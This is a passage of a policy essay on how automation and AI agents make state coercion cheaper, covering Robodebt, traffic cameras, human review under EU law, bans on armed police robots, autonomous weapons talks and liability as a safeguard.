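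On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

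Anthropic's position resembles Xu's more than Walters's, because the department can buy models from other companies. Anthropic's refusal can block a use only if the other capable suppliers also refuse, and they have now seen what may happen to a company that does. The dispute also shows a limit of law-following AI. An agent that did anything lawful and nothing unlawful would suit the department's "any lawful use" clause. It would refuse autonomous attacks or mass surveillance only where the law prohibited them, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule them out even where they were lawful.

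### Agents that check evidence and write appeals

The same fall in cost could make coercion more accurate. If an agent could get and compare one person's payslips for A$10, checking all 433,000 people billed under Robodebt would have cost about A$4.3 million, a small fraction of what the scheme cost the government. An agency that wanted to claim only real debts could afford to check every one, but the lower cost wouldn't help if no senior official wanted to find mistakes.

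An agent's refusals would also be more uniform than people's. When one clerk refuses to send a debt notice, a colleague may send it. An agent that handles every case would either stop all the notices or send them all, without the leniency that some human staff show. Before using the agent, a government could test whether it refuses unlawful orders by giving it some, which it can't really do with its clerks. It could also use the results to choose the most obedient model.

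People facing a fine or debt can use agents too. A 50% chance of overturning a $50 speed-camera ticket is worth $25, which is too little to justify two hours of effort but enough to justify five minutes with an agent. Simple software was already helping people appeal in 2016, when the maker of DoNotPay, a chatbot that asked a few fixed questions and then wrote the appeal, said it had overturned about 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one, so these appeals may not work as well in harder cases.

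Companies that depend on people not responding have the most to lose. If AI agents raised the share of people sued for debt in Los Angeles who respond from 6% to 30%, the court would have five times as many contested cases, and debt buyers would have to produce evidence in cases they now win by default. Many small lawsuits would no longer be worth filing. But debt buyers can use agents too, so defendants' advantage may last only where a judge insists on original records that the buyer doesn't have.

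In the tax example, raising the appeal rate from 5% to 20% would bring 30,000 appeals a year to an office that can decide 750. The agency might bring fewer cases, charge a fee to appeal or let AI agents decide the appeals. Bringing fewer cases would raise the threshold for coercion again. A fee would discourage appeals from people billed for small amounts, whether or not they owed the money. If AI agents decided the appeals, a person would be unlikely to read the file before it reached a judge.

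People also cannot appeal a decision they don't know about, which was a problem under Robodebt. A personal agent that monitored someone's official accounts could find a debt letter and draft a reply, but the people with the most to lose from a stopped benefit may be the least likely to have such an agent.

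## Rules that make machine coercion harder to use, and how well they work

Legislators wrote many laws assuming that police would lack the staff to enforce them fully and would let some offenders off. Hartzog and colleagues conclude that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep or add human effort at another. For example, if cameras find the violations, a person should check the photographs, and if software also decides who is guilty, people should hear the appeals.

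In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, an automated system could have issued a typical driver more than 500 tickets for a one-hour trip, on a commuting route that never had more than two police cars. Such a system measures speed continuously and can treat each reading as an offence. A city could easily program it to issue one ticket per trip, but someone would have to decide to do that. Nobody had to make that decision when an officer had to stop the car.

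The law already imposes this kind of inefficiency elsewhere. Police have the equipment to listen to far more phone calls than they do, but they need authorisation for each wiretap.

### The case against deliberate inefficiency

Inefficient enforcement also protects people who break good laws. New York's speed cameras reduced crashes, so a rule that made them less effective would probably lead to more injuries. Inefficient enforcement also preserves police discretion, which officers can use unfairly. Hartzog and colleagues concede this, citing the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who points out that officers often stop drivers as a pretext to look for other crimes. Automated enforcement could end many of those stops.

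The strength of the argument depends on the kind of inefficiency. In the worked example, an institution with a threshold of 10 acted on 9,000 cases with an average value of 55. Suppose a legislature wants only 4,000 acts. If it restricts the sensors so that the institution sees a random 44% of cases, the average value stays at 55, and people escape only by luck. If it instead makes the institution put 50 more units of effort into every case, the threshold returns to 60. The institution then drops the weak and trivial cases first, and the 4,000 that remain have an average value of 80.

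Iowa City drafted an ordinance that barred using traffic cameras, number-plate readers and drones to enforce traffic laws unless an officer was present, saw the violation and personally issued the ticket. That condition makes the camera nearly pointless, because the officer has already seen the violation. If a rule is too strict to enforce fully, relaxing it, as Fresno did, is fairer than catching a few people at random.

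### Human review

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work.

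An institution can try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Courts have partly closed this gap. The Amsterdam court disregarded Uber's human checks as "purely symbolic", and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But someone has to sue first, and by then the person may already have lost the job or been refused the loan.

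The EU AI Act has more detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, immigration and public benefits. The people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them. The act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. It excludes military systems. It also excludes simple software that only applies rules people have written, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

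These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in June the EU's member states gave final approval to changes that postpone them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new deadline for policing, benefits and similar uses is 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026), and the act takes full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, but considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time.

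Evidence on whether reviewers really stop bad cases is thin. The best available figures come from very different systems:

| Reviewer | Cases | Time spent | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer in Modesto, California, checking red-light photographs | About 40 a day | A few hours a day | About 20% |
| Queensland officials checking phone and seat-belt photographs | 137,000 in 2024 | Not published | Up to 17% |
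| Australian officials checking job seekers' alleged failures | 18,170 in 27 months | Included talking to the job seeker | 27% |
| US official checking a list of foreign students | 734 within a day | At most 2 minutes each | None |

A high rejection rate can mean that the reviewer is careful or that the machine is bad, so these figures don't show which reviewers are more careful. They do show that review can stop many sanctions. The Modesto officer, Steve Silva, rejected cases when he couldn't identify the driver or when a large vehicle hid the line on the road. "Any doubt goes to the citizens," he told a journalist whom Hartzog and colleagues quote.

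Silva could do this because a photograph usually shows what he needed to know. The Australian officials had to talk to job seekers to learn that someone had been ill. Nothing in the student list distinguished a serious offence from a dismissed charge, so giving reviewers more time with it would have helped little.

The time an official has for each case still matters. If Silva spent three hours on his 40 cases, he took four or five minutes over each and could have handled about 100 in a full day. An official who approves 500 a day has less than a minute per case. People also tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect the computer is malfunctioning, according to research by the law professor Danielle Citron that Hartzog and colleagues cite. In Michigan, the agency reversed nearly half of the re-examined fraud findings that had involved some human work.

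An agency could test its reviewers by slipping cases it knows to be wrong into the queue. If they approve 90 out of 100 of these, the review is mostly a formality. This test would be cheap, and more informative than a rule that only requires a human in the process. Requiring two people to approve separately, as Queensland does for camera fines, also makes it harder to carry out a bad order, unless the second person just copies the first.

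### Proof and a hearing before the sanction

Robodebt's victims could appeal, and many who did got their debts set aside, but this did little for those who didn't appeal. The figures for each version of the scheme in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews started. About 81% of them began after the start of 2017, by which time the press had already reported false debts. A check before the debt notice was sent would have protected people who never appealed.

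The Royal Commission made 56 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them, some only in principle. Several would make it easier for people to be heard, for example by requiring the benefits agency to let them respond by phone or in person as well as online, and to record circumstances that make it hard for someone to deal with a compliance check. The government also promised to put new legal duties on officials who respond to the Ombudsman, whom one senior official had misled about Robodebt.

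The Australian government rejected one change that the Robodebt commission called for in its closing observation, which was to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents. The government replied that ministers need to speak frankly in private. That concern is fair, but secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to discover that the Robodebt proposal had misled Cabinet.

The commission wanted agencies to explain in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules in the software. In 2023 the government committed to a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" along those lines. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change to the Privacy Act will require agencies and larger companies to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make or help to make, and what personal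 information the programs use. Robodebt's victims could have learned from such a policy that a computer was involved, but not that their own debts were wrong.

The court in the Amato case declared that averaged income alone can't prove a debt. Rules about evidence like this one protect even people who never respond. Many people billed under Robodebt never replied, and most people sued for debt in Los Angeles don't either, so a right to a hearing gives little protection if the institution wins by default. An agency should need enough evidence to justify a sanction even if the person doesn't respond.

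Even that rule works only if someone applies it, and the Los Angeles audit found some judgments that the court should never have granted. Checking first also delays the recovery of real debts and gives dishonest people time to move their money, so it makes more sense for a disputed welfare debt than for a bank account that a fraudster is emptying.

### Limits on quantity and money

New York State limited when and where the city could use speed cameras, and the number of fines jumped when the state relaxed the limits on hours. But such limits protect drivers regardless of their speed, so someone passing a school at 60 mph can avoid a fine just as someone going 36 can. Limiting locations may also do little to limit the number of cameras. The state restricted the city to 750 school zones, but by 2023 the city had 2,277 active cameras, an average of at least three per permitted zone.

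California's 2023 speed-camera law limits San Francisco to 33 cameras and Los Angeles to 125. If a camera has not reduced speeding enough after 18 months, the city can keep it only if it also alters the street to slow traffic. Cities must spend any fine revenue left after the programme's costs on such alterations, so they can't use the cameras to fill a general budget gap.

Rules about money change B, the institution's benefit from acting. The best evidence that they might reduce trivial fines comes from Massachusetts, where town police were more likely to fine drivers if the town was short of money, but state police were not. Sending fine revenue elsewhere might remove this incentive, though state and town police differ in other ways. Reserving the money for a good cause is a weaker safeguard. Western Australia spends its camera fines on road safety, but a government can cut its other road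 spending and use the savings however it likes.

### Bans on armed police robots

Inspection and paperwork can make a dangerous machine harder to use, while a ban removes the option. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that many Americans are realising no law protects them from armed police drones and robots. In June 2026 EFF had called for bans that cover both drones and robots, and that rule out pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers as well as deadly force. It also said cities should not buy armed machines. By this standard San Francisco's reversal was not enough, because it concerned only deadly force by robots.

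The Electronic Frontier Foundation doesn't trust manufacturers to restrain themselves. The chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said in June that it was misguided for a company to write rules against certain uses of its products by customers. He was answering a question about the military, but a police department could reasonably expect the same attitude.

The proposals now before legislators vary a good deal:

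- In New York City, a bill introduced in April would stop police from using or threatening to use an armed robot, or using any robot in a way likely to injure someone (Hoodline (2026)). It would put into law what is now only a police policy, but it excludes drones.
- In Atlanta, Councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari has introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act (WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026)).
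- A New York State proposal would stop only civilians from arming robots, while one in Montana would also bind local police (Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*).

The most detailed rules are in the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), in the version a committee recommended in May. It covers drones and treats irritants and projectiles as weapons. Police could use an armed robot only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, or for related testing and training. They would have to list every use in a quarterly public report, and anyone harmed by a violation could sue and recover legal fees.

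Police would also need a warrant to send such a robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. This requirement would apply even when no officer is in danger, so it avoids the flaw in the 60-day limit on military action.

The drawback of a ban this broad is that it would apparently have prohibited police from using a robot to release chemical munitions at the Albuquerque motel, where an armed man surrendered without police shooting him. It would still allow an unarmed robot to take away a suspect's gun during a standoff, as one did in Los Angeles County. I would allow robots to release irritants in a siege, with a warrant where possible and a public report each time. I would forbid this in ordinary arrests, because Chicago's experience with Tasers suggests officers would use the irritants freely.

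There is almost no evidence that such bans reduce wrongful force, because American police have rarely used armed robots. The exception for destroying property could become a loophole, since an explosive that breaches a wall can kill the person behind it.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks concern weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Halfway through the conference, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But decisions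 require consensus, and countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to be bound.

The conference president said the next stage should work out which weapons to forbid and which to regulate. Even a strong treaty would leave out much of the coercion described so far, because people still make the decisions. Pilots steer Haiti's explosive drones, and Israeli officers approved the names that Lavender produced. Some officers took only 20 seconds, so a rule that requires a human decision doesn't guarantee that the person will consider it carefully.

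A draft US Senate defence bill has the same weakness. It would ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), but an army under time pressure may consider a few seconds of judgment appropriate. The draft's ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States is clearer because it names the acts it forbids.

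### Making wrongful acts expensive

Liability can discourage weak cases without slowing down strong ones. In the tax example, an agency with an AI agent and a one-hour review spends $80 on a case. It would pursue a weak case with a 40% chance of recovering $300, because the expected recovery is $120. If it must pay $100 to everyone it bills wrongly, and every failed case is a wrong bill, the expected payment on the weak case is 60% of $100, or $60. The total cost rises to $140, and the agency drops the case. A case with a 90% chance of success has an expected recovery of $270 and a total cost of $90, so the agency still pursues it.

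Compensation deters weak cases only if the agency expects to pay it. If only one wrongly billed person in 20 makes a claim, the expected payment falls from $60 to $3, and the weak case is worth pursuing again. Agencies should therefore pay compensation automatically whenever they withdraw a sanction as mistaken, since a state that only cancels or refunds a wrong fine loses little by having issued it.

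Robodebt shows how late liability can take effect. The two compensation payments total A$587 million, or about A$1,360 for each person with an unlawful debt, and some people will wait until at least 2028 to be paid. Taxpayers fund the compensation, so the officials who ran the scheme had little reason to consider it. The government stopped averaging before it had agreed to pay any compensation, because it expected to lose on the law.

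Automatic payments would also give agencies a reason to avoid admitting mistakes, so an outside body would need to audit a sample of cases. Liability for mistakes does not discourage agencies from punishing trivial violations, because a household that did water its lawn on the wrong night has no claim, however petty the fine.

| What machines lower | Safeguard that restores it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
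| Staff time per case (*c*) | Human review before the sanction | One official approves hundreds of cases a day |
| Cost of proving the case (part of *c*) | Evidence required even if the person stays silent | Nobody checks the evidence |
| Danger to the institution's people (*r*) | Warrants that apply whoever or whatever enters, and bans on armed robots | The rule leaves out drones |
| Political and legal damage (*a*) | Automatic compensation, lawsuits and public records of each use | Payment comes years later, from taxpayers |
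| Difficulty of getting people to act (*q*) | Separate approval by people who can refuse | The second person copies the first |
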